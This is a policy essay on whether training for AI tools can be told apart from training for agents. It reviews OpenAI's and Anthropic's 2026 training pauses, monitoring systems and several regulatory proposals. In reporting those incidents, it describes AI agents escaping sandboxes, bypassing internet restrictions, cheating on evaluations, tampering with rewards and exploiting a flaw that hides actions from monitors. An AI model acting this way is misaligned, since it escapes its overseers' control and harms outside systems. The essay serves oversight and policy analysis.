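Suppose an inspector had a perfect test for multi-step tool-using RL. If the inspector tested only the final training run, they would find no such RL for either the LIMI model or the Kimi-Dev agent. If they tested every run that contributed to the weights, they would find it for LIMI, because Zhipu AI had used such RL in developing GLM-4.5. They would still find none for Kimi-Dev, whose published history contains RL only on single replies. To find any agentic RL behind Kimi-Dev, the inspector would have to trace the demonstrations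 back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another company's model.

Tracing a model's training back even one step may be difficult. Xiao and colleagues could download GLM-4.5's weights, but they had no reason to have Zhipu AI's training logs. An inspector who visited their laboratory would find a complete and honest record of a small supervised run, and would have to ask another company, possibly in another country, for the earlier records.

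The final run can also be tiny. LIMI's demonstrations amount to about 3.3 million tokens, roughly one seven-millionth of the 23 trillion in GLM-4.5's earlier training. In further tests of *Kimi-Dev*, turning each copy of the model into an agent took between a few minutes and two hours. Baker and colleagues' verification methods cover only much larger runs. When a developer does end with RL, the purpose may be unrelated to agency. For example, the last stage of GLM-4.5's post-training corrected mixed languages, repetition and formatting errors, which often affected fewer than 1% of its outputs.

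An inspector would learn more from the middle of the process, where the agent transcripts are part of the declared data and anyone with access can read them. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a measurement that might help. Its developers track how well each saved copy of their model predicts transcripts of competent agents that it has not trained on, in bits per byte:

BPB = −(log₂ of the probability the model gives the transcript) / (length of the transcript in bytes)

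If a 1,000-byte transcript gets a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, the score is 0.4, and a lower score means a better prediction. An inspector with the saved copies could look for the point where the score on agent transcripts drops faster than the score on ordinary text. That point would suggest when the model learned agent behaviour, whether or not RL was involved. The drop would not show that the model can act as well as it predicts. The same drop would appear in the training of a permitted coding assistant, because developers train both coding assistants and agents on transcripts of software repair.

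## Lines that developers have drawn in their own training

In 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests, OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide which training to stop and which to continue. Nobody asked them to separate tool training from agent training, but they could read all their own code and logs, and they had a strong commercial reason to exempt any training they thought harmless. Their decisions are the closest so far to a practical test of whether anyone can sort training runs, and by which properties.

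### July: code and internet access

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first paused inference by its frontier models for every run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. This stopped most multi-step training, because RL uses inference to produce the rollouts it scores. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI also shut down the container service used in its training on 20 July and later restored it with restrictions.

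An engineer can check both properties in a run's settings, but using them to sort the earlier examples gives odd results. A frontier model practising maths with a Python interpreter or repairing software would have had to stop. Luo and colleagues' errand model placed orders in simulated shops by calling the shops' own functions. If those functions could neither run the model's code nor reach the internet, a frontier model could have kept practising such purchases while its maths practice was paused. That result suited OpenAI's aim of preventing escapes, but a tools-only rule should produce nearly the opposite.

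OpenAI took much longer to decide what could restart than to shut things down. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. RL on the newest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. On 18 August, four weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

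### August: the capability of the model

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model. Critical is a level in the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The strictest controls applied to work with Astra and to cyber-related work with any model. By 18 August, engineers had still not moved many Astra workloads to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, but that purpose did not exempt the work from the controls.

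OpenAI also requires monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers all inference with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference.

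The monitoring rule is more selective than a test for tool calls alone, because it exempts small models. A regulator could copy it and avoid false alarms about a university's maths solver. But a leading developer's assistants and agents would both exceed the threshold, and they would often be the same model.

Part of OpenAI's definition of Critical comes close to autonomy, since it covers a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". But OpenAI learned that Astra might qualify from tests on a model it had already trained to a considerable level. A regulator approving a training plan in advance would still need to predict the result.

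An outsider would probably not have noticed the August restrictions. In the week after 7 August, the share of OpenAI's chips assigned to Astra-class models, its most sensitive work, fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used roughly a quarter of the chips in the analysis and that total use fell by only about 2%, so an inspector measuring power draw would have seen almost no change.

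### September: a search task

The next pause began with a task typical of research-tool training. On 20 September, OpenAI was training a model to find information about the person who wrote a blog post, using clues from the post and other biographical details. The model was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it got round a network restriction and reached the live internet.

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the monitoring system detected this in less than 15 minutes, but the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had planned for it to. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

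OpenAI then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to a statement reproduced in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Any broad definition of tool use includes the maths interpreter, the search engine and the simulated shop. Training on single text replies could continue, as could work with weaker models. This was the widest of OpenAI's lines, and the only one that clearly put all four earlier example tasks on the same side.

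A search task is the standard way to train a research assistant, so an inspector applying a tools-only rule might have approved this run as tool training. The inspector would have had no reason to object to the reward either. OpenAI abandoned the model even though, by its own account, the reward already correctly penalised the behaviour.

The incident shows that the subject of a training task is a poor guide to how the model will behave during training. When a general model is asked for a blogger's name, it can still use everything it has learned elsewhere, including how to write code and look for ways round an obstacle. The incident doesn't show that research assistants are as dangerous as autonomous agents once people are using them.

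### October: the same skills without the live internet

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of 11 days, which starts on the day of the incident. OpenAI kept its rule that frontier models train without access to the live internet, but it had strengthened the barriers that enforce it.

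OpenAI trains its models in what it calls an offline world. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) carries the company's statement, which describes a stored copy of the web where models can still practise searching, browsing and operating applications. The models keep their browsers, computer-use software and coding environments. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* adds that the offline world has its own search index and a message board, so agents can also practise working together. OpenAI says that training and most testing don't need the live internet.

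If a regulator had treated live internet access as the mark of agent training, OpenAI's offline runs would not have counted, even though the company was training models to power agents. The Malayalam-language newspaper Madhyamam reports that Anthropic also temporarily removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations.

An inspector could monitor the traffic from outside but would struggle to establish that the training systems have no internet access. OpenAI kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication, so an inspector would have to distinguish permitted traffic from an escape. Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the training systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that they found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services".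 A declared setting can also be wrong, as it was for the September run, which OpenAI sincerely believed had "no live internet".

Physically separating the data centres from all outside networks would make verification simpler. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who says developers would then have to station research teams at data centres around the world and doubts that the extra security would be worth the cost. OpenAI intends to keep models offline until its safeguards improve enough to justify wider access, but Diario TI points out that the company hasn't specified what improvements are needed.

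### Anthropic sorts by environment

Anthropic drew its line inside the training run. After reporting on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, it paused "higher-risk" RL environments for its pre-release models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that most RL has resumed. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review, and others for a better version of a classifier that looks for escape attempts.

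A developer can remove individual environments in this way and leave the rest of the training intact. An inspector would need to do the same to take the agent training out of a mixed run. Anthropic gives no criteria for "higher-risk", though the classifier suggests that escapes were again the main concern. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an environment for a coding assistant would have counted, or whether another developer would have sorted the same environments the same way.

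Anthropic has published more about an earlier attempt to sort environments by quality. In April, it froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It set a specification for environments and rewards, rebuilt its review process, and required staff to recertify each repaired environment before using it again. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks and rewards a model could earn by cheating.

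The reviewers made mistakes even with full access. Developers had been producing environments faster than Anthropic could check them, and some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false positives. Anthropic also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which the company tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide its reasoning. An honest declaration of the recipe for those runs could still have been wrong about what the training rewarded.

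The workload would be a problem for an inspector too. If an automated check flagged 10% of the 14,601 environments in *Train What You Deploy* and a person spent half an hour on each flagged one, the review for a single model would take about 730 hours, or 18 weeks for one full-time reviewer. An environment that will make a model too autonomous is also harder to recognise than a broken test.

Anthropic also tested whether the faults it was looking for matter by training a large model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In tests with simulated tool calls, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour.

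If Anthropic is right, a faulty environment is one of the better warning signs in a training run, whatever the developer is trying to build. A model can learn from a broken test that cheating works, whether it is being trained as a coding assistant that a programmer will supervise or as an autonomous engineer.

### A register of agentic work

In November, OpenAI introduced a system that would make some of this sorting easier. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job that runs a model, including jobs that produce rollouts for training. According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, each job gets a unique identifier when a researcher starts it. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission to continue. If staff or a monitor withdraws that permission, the output stops within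 35 seconds.

OpenAI also requires researchers to link every job that involves "agentic inference" to an approved *safety case*, a written argument for why the work is safe enough to go ahead. Of these rules, this one comes closest to using "agent" as a label for training, but the label describes how the model runs during a job. Training a permitted research assistant to search the web would presumably get the same label, so an inspector couldn't use it to tell which product the training is for.

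The register could still help an inspector who gained access to it, because it would list the jobs and the safety case behind each one, which is more than the logs of a single run provide. OpenAI put the permission check in the software that runs its models because its research jobs are decentralised and change frequently. That would also make it hard for an inspector to rely on reading each job's code. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that, as of 3 December, OpenAI had published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it had stopped a job or acted on a false alert.

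OpenAI's other recent lines don't mention agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sorts the company's work into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also proposed that developers agree on a limit based on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code.

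Perplexity would be a poor substitute for a test of agency, because it leaves out post-training. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's perplexity graph, although almost three years separate them. The Future of Life Institute used GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy. By the time of GPT-5.2, OpenAI was selling models that could work alone on long coding tasks.

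### How much the sorting proves

| Line | Property | Who could observe it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Ability to run code or reach the internet | Staff who can read a run's settings | Immediate shutdown, then weeks of individual review |
| OpenAI, August | Model capability, combined with tool use for the monitoring rule | Staff who can test the model and read the settings | Many Astra workloads still paused after 11 days |
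| OpenAI, September | Any tool use by the most capable models | Staff who can read the settings | Decision within five days of the incident |
| OpenAI, October | Live internet access | Staff, and to some extent anyone who can monitor network traffic | 11 days of testing and repairs before the restart |
| Anthropic, summer | Risk of the environment | Staff who can read the environments and rollouts | Several weeks, with some reviews unfinished |

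This record lends support to the view that inspectors could enforce a tools-only rule. Developers can list their training jobs, identify the software and model each one uses, and stop selected jobs without closing the whole company. They did so within weeks, under pressure, with systems they hadn't designed for the purpose. If a government could define prohibited agent training by properties such as a job's software and model, a cooperative developer could probably comply fairly quickly.

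The record is much less useful for the definition. The companies were mainly concerned with containment, meaning whether a model could reach systems it was supposed to leave alone. Their criteria grouped the training of research tools and coding assistants with agent training. Under those criteria, the companies may even have stopped training a maths solver in July while continuing to train a simulated shopper.

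A line between tool and agent training may still exist, since neither company was looking for one. But both had a reason to look for exemptions. OpenAI writes that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If its staff had believed that training for tools was safer than training for agents, they could have avoided much of this by letting tool training continue. They apparently thought that the model's capability and access were better guides to the danger.

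All this sorting also depended on access that no government inspector has. The outside organisations that came closest to having it were METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, which conducted a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

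## Rules that would restore a visible difference, and what they would cost

Developers train assistants and agents in the same way because it works well and no law stops them. A government could change that by prohibiting the shared method, requiring a different one, or keeping training runs small and approving the methods they use. It could also test what a finished model can do, or restrict how people use it, instead of looking for the difference in training. Each of these five rules would give an inspector something definite to check, though some would remove many of the products that a tools-only rule is meant to keep.

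### Prohibiting the shared method

The bluntest rule would ban all multi-step tool-using RL above some scale, whatever the product is for. An inspector would check the training code for rollouts in which the model's text alternates with results from outside software. The closest real example is OpenAI's September pause, when the company stopped all tool use by its most capable models and was able to apply the restriction within days. But that was a temporary response to an incident, and neither Aguirre nor the Future of Life Institute proposes a permanent ban on this kind of training.

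The phrase "above some scale" needs a careful definition. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight the model uses, and training on it takes roughly six more. A million rollouts of 30,000 tokens each, by a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would therefore take about 2.4 × 10²² operations. A limit on that total would most restrict products with long rollouts. Luo and colleagues' research model averaged about 40,000 tokens per attempt and their errand model a little over 5,000, so under the same limit the errand model could practise nearly eight times as often. A regulator would do better to define scale by the model's capability, as OpenAI did for its monitoring rule, and exempt small models.

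The ban would still allow AlphaFold and chat models trained on single replies. It would prohibit the kind of training used for o3, codex-1 and very probably DeepSeek-V4, so users would lose the successors to most current coding and research assistants. People could still connect a text-trained model to software, but the maths results described earlier suggest that the model would use it less well.

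A developer could also get an agent without breaking the rule. The Kimi-Dev agent learned multi-step work by imitating transcripts of Claude, with no multi-step RL of its own. The regulator could extend the ban to training on agent transcripts, but then inspectors would have to search trillions of tokens of training data for them, and the web already contains many such transcripts.

A defender of the ban can accept some of these misses. If no one may train better agents by RL, developers who rely on imitation will soon have no better agents to copy. Zhai and Shao's results also suggest that RL lets agents combine steps that the original model could not. The ban might therefore hold agents near their present level without eliminating them, which could be enough for someone who fears much more capable ones.

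### Training a model to explain instead of to succeed

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants developers to change their training objectives. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probability of different explanations of the world and use those estimates to answer questions. It would not be rewarded for bringing about any outcome. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea.

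The system has two parts. A *world model* produces theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses the theories to answer questions. The probability of a theory follows Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The last term is the *prior*, the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data, and it favours simpler theories. To answer a question, the system averages over the theories instead of betting on one:

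P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose a program has begun to fail its tests. One theory is that a library update broke it (prior 0.2), and the other is that a programmer made a mistake in today's code (prior 0.8). Then yesterday's code fails too, which has a probability of 0.9 under the library theory and 0.1 under the mistake theory. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.18 and 0.08, which normalize to 69% for the library theory and 31% for the mistake theory. If undoing the update would fix the problem with probability 0.95 under the library theory and 0.05 under the mistake theory, the system calculates about a 67% chance that undoing it would work.

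Real data allow far too many theories to list, so a neural network has to learn to sample them. Bengio and colleagues suggest *generative flow networks* for this, which build an explanation piece by piece and receive a score for the finished one. The method is mathematically close to RL, but ordinary RL on the two theories above would learn to produce the higher-scoring one every time, while a generative flow network learns to produce them in proportion to their scores, 69% and 31% of the time.

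An inspector who looked only for multi-step attempts with a score at the end would mistake the training of a Scientist AI for agent training. It would be more useful to check what goes into the score, which in a Scientist AI depends on a fixed body of data and the simplicity of the theory, not on whether a test passed or a customer got their order. The inspector would also have to check how the developer prepared the data, because a model that merely imitates text can pick up the goals of the people who wrote it. Bengio and colleagues want the system to treat a sentence in its training text as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as a fact, and to explain why that person wrote it.

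A law requiring this design would rule out almost every current general assistant, since their developers trained them to imitate people, to please them or to succeed at tasks. It is hard to judge what users would get in return, because the 2025 paper is a research proposal, not a report on a working system at the scale of GPT or Claude. A Scientist AI that worked as hoped could keep much of the value of a research assistant by suggesting hypotheses, estimating how likely each is, and recommending the experiment that would best distinguish them.

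It would still be easy to build an agent around such a model. A scaffold could list three commands and ask the model how likely the bug is to be gone if each command runs. If the answers are 20%, 55% and 35%, the scaffold runs the second command, adds the result to the data and asks again. This repeats Karnofsky's pair of programs from 2012, with the execute step back in ordinary code where an inspector could read it.

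Bengio and colleagues' remedy is to also use a Scientist AI as a guardrail, which estimates the probability that an action will cause serious harm and blocks the action if that probability is above some limit. If the second command had a 3% chance of serious harm and the limit were 1%, the scaffold would have to try the third. But a person who builds a scaffold can leave out this check, and a scaffold that only maximises the chance of success will bypass a security restriction whenever that looks like the best route. So the design is a good way to separate tool training from agent training, but another rule would have to deal with misuse.

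### Small runs and approved methods

In 2012 Karnofsky criticised the charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people go on using current AI.

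The proposed limits depend on the amount of computation used in training. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval, and the coalition would monitor the run. Runs below 10²² would need no approval and would not be monitored.

| Training | Operations | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| LIMI, one pass through its 78 demonstrations | At most 7 × 10¹⁸ | Free |
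| talkie-1930, pretraining | About 2 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| Kimi-Dev, mid-training alone | About 6.5 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 5 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The last two figures come from Scher and colleagues, and the others assume six operations per weight per token. The upper limit is a thousandth of the Future of Life Institute's cap on training, and it would prohibit new models on the scale of some that anyone can already download.

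Inspectors would mostly check chips. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a common NVIDIA chip) outside a monitored facility. Because better algorithms can make a small training run more capable, the coalition would also restrict research that advances frontier AI or undermines verification. It would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations.

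The authority that approves the middle band has to decide which methods to accept, and a whitelist would make its decisions predictable. There is little reason to keep agentic RL off the list for a narrow system, such as a bidding bot with no pretrained language model behind it. For general language models, it should probably not be listed, at least not without conditions, because it has done much to make them better at long tasks. But leaving it off would also stop developers from training new coding assistants, and a conditional entry ("only for supervised assistants") would bring back the distinction that inspectors can't see. The likely compromise is to approve individual environments, which would require the slow review work that Anthropic had to do in 2026.

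The computation limit does less to control agent training on top of existing models. Scher and colleagues define scale as total training computation. If that total includes a model's earlier training, nobody could lawfully train DeepSeek-R1 even a little further. If it resets with each new run, the LIMI team's work would need no approval.

A hidden violation could also be small. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them perform 10²² operations in about 18 days and 2 × 10²³ in a year. In monitored facilities, inspectors must first distinguish training from inference, and reinforcement learning makes that harder.

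People who don't expect catastrophe will object to the draft's drawbacks. It would end the growth of general models, including tools, and Scher and colleagues also list the loss of the American lead in AI and the risk of leaking secrets to inspectors. They answer that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify far stricter precautions than governments take against lesser dangers. They also admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that models trained at the limit will become more capable as methods improve. The coalition could respond by lowering the thresholds, but each reduction would bring more ordinary research under inspection.

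### Testing what the system can do

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit one class of system, which it defines by capability, not by autonomy or how the developer trained the model.

Sanders and Casar have published two definitions of the systems their bill covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their early one-page summary, includes any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or which someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their press release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is narrower and requires the system to exceed human performance "across most domains". Both definitions also include systems capable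 of disempowering humanity.

The choice of wording can decide whether a model is prohibited. Suppose a model is tested on 100 kinds of mental work and beats people at 40, equals them at 30 and does worse at 30. The summary's wording would probably prohibit the model, since it matches or beats people at 70 of the 100, but the press release's wording would not, since the model doesn't beat people at most of them.

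A passive system that only answers questions could meet either definition, while a moderately capable agent could run unattended for a week without meeting either. The ban therefore targets the wrong property for a tools-only rule, although its sponsors may not mind, since they want to prevent machines that nobody can control. The clause about easy modification does cover scaffolds, but like Aguirre's appendix, it requires inspectors to judge what a system might become.

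The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules and a review process. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is the bottom of the range Aguirre gives for models like GPT, Claude and Gemini, so the pause would stop their successors whether the developer meant to sell a chatbot or an agent. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that after the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop the models the bill covers and separate approval to deploy them. The department could order a dangerous system modified, disconnected from the internet or shut down.

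An inspector would test saved copies of a model during training. Developers could get round a rule based on any of the candidate features of the training procedure by choosing another method, but they couldn't avoid these tests that way, because an agent built from transcripts and an agent built by RL would take the same ones. However, a test can only find an ability that the model already has. The sponsors evidently expect some late discoveries, because they have the department supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems.

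The tests are also unreliable, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue that regulating models case by case will fail because scientists don't know how to determine a model's future dangers. They were criticising Amodei's proposals, but a ban that depends on tests has the same problem.

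Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. That is a fair complaint about the summary's wording. The sponsors can answer it by keeping the narrower version and having the department publish the tests and pass marks, so that developers know in advance what would be prohibited. Any pass mark will be somewhat arbitrary, but a developer facing up to 20 years in prison would surely prefer one to a phrase as vague as "a broad range".

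The bill is still in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, according to Landes, but the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January, and President Trump opposes slowing AI down.

### Regulating autonomy in use

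The remaining design leaves training alone. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from what it is capable of. A very capable model can wait for instructions, and a weak one can run unattended. They define five levels by the role left to the user:

| Level | The user's role | How it might work with a coding model |
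|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The programmer directs the work and asks for help with particular steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two share the planning and the work, and the programmer can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The model leads, and asks the programmer for preferences and expert advice |
| 4 | Approver | The model asks only for permission at risky or blocked steps |
| 5 | Observer | The programmer can watch, and can stop the work in an emergency |

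Feng and colleagues suggest *autonomy certificates*, in which an independent body states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its abilities and surroundings. A regulator could adapt this into a tools-only rule, which they don't propose, by permitting general systems up to level 2, say, and prohibiting them at levels 4 and 5. Level 3 would be disputed. Autonomy levels fit the definition of a tool better than any feature of training does, because the definition is about who makes the decisions.

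It also suits products like GPT-5-Codex, which people can use either interactively or unattended. The regulator could allow interactive use and prohibit unattended use without taking the model off the market. An inspector would examine the product's permission settings and a sample of its session logs to see how often a person made a real choice. Users would lose little besides the unattended modes.

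However, a nominal choice is easy to arrange. If a model makes 300 tool calls in an hour and a person must approve every one, the person has 12 seconds for each and will soon stop reading. An inspector could check the logs for this, since a user who approves all 300 requests within two seconds each is in effect only observing.

Anyone who has the model's weights can also remove the approval step by running the model in a simple scaffold. The regulator could require companies that host models to enforce the limit on their own servers, which would cover most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic but nobody who runs a downloaded model. A rule about products also wouldn't cover what models do before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and the model that reached the live internet in September was still in training. Requiring certificates for internal use as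 well would help, but the regulator would then have to set a level for millions of training rollouts that have no user, and every one would be at level 5 or beyond.

### Where Amodei's outline fits

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published an outline for legislation that borrows from several of these designs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants to slow it enough for safety work to keep up. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises the five principles he wants the law to follow.

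Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it, begin to use it internally, and release it. Government bodies or approved third parties would test and audit the models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. The authorities could stop a model's training or release if it posed an unacceptable risk or if its safeguards fell short of the standard for its level of capability. For about 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a model much more capable than its predecessors to help improve the next generation.

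None of this requires anyone to tell a tool from an agent. The standards are based on capability, as in the Sanders-Casar bill, but the authorities would judge each model separately instead of banning a whole class of models. The evaluators would provide the access that the first three designs need. If a government later adopted a test for agent training, people who could read the code and rollouts would already be in place.

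The waiting period is a rule about use. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it may still use a new model for safety and security research. An evaluator would have to decide whether an experiment run by the model serves safety or makes the next model more capable, which is difficult because the same training code can do both. This is still easier than predicting from a training plan what customers will do with a product, because the work is already under way, it has a stated purpose, and the evaluator can ask someone about it.

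Permitted products would be delayed but would mostly survive. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Critics think the outline gives up too little. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the assessments and audits but doubts they would be effective, since a company could write a report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He also finds that the laboratories have not given their evaluators the full access they promised.

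Anthropic may not push hard for it. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a draft from the company that set a much higher bar, letting the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Amodei now says he wants the authorities to be able to act much earlier. The easiest way to find out would be to put his outline into a bill and see whether Anthropic supports it.

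### The five designs compared

Codex-1 is a convenient test case because a programmer can review each of its changes or leave it to work alone. A ban on the shared method would have stopped OpenAI from training it, and so would a requirement to train only Scientist AIs. MIRI's limit would very probably have stopped it too, because the underlying model is so large. Whether the Sanders-Casar definition would cover it depends on tests of the finished model. Only the limit on autonomy in use would treat its two uses differently, as a tools-only rule was supposed to, but that limit is also the easiest for a user with the weights to remove.

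A government could combine the designs by limiting autonomy in hosted products and capping the scale of new training, so that the agents people build from downloaded weights stay less capable. It would then have to accept the losses in both rows of the table.

| Design | Clarity of the line | Permitted products lost | Agents it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit multi-step tool-using RL above some scale | High for an inspector who can read the code | Successors to most coding and research assistants | Agents trained on transcripts or demonstrations; agents built from existing models |
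| Require Scientist AI training | High if the inspector can read the scoring function and check the data | Nearly all current general assistants, until a replacement works at scale | Scaffolds that carry out the model's best-rated action |
| Limit scale and approve methods (MIRI) | High for large runs; uncertain for RL on existing models | New general models of every kind; existing ones stay | Small runs on existing models, and small hidden clusters |
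| Prohibit by tested capability (Sanders-Casar) | Low until somebody fixes the tests and pass marks | Any tool above the pass mark; during the pause, all new large models | Agents below the pass mark; abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Limit autonomy in use | Fairly high for hosted products; low where approval is a formality | Unattended modes only | Downloaded models in a scaffold; agents that cause harm during training or testing |
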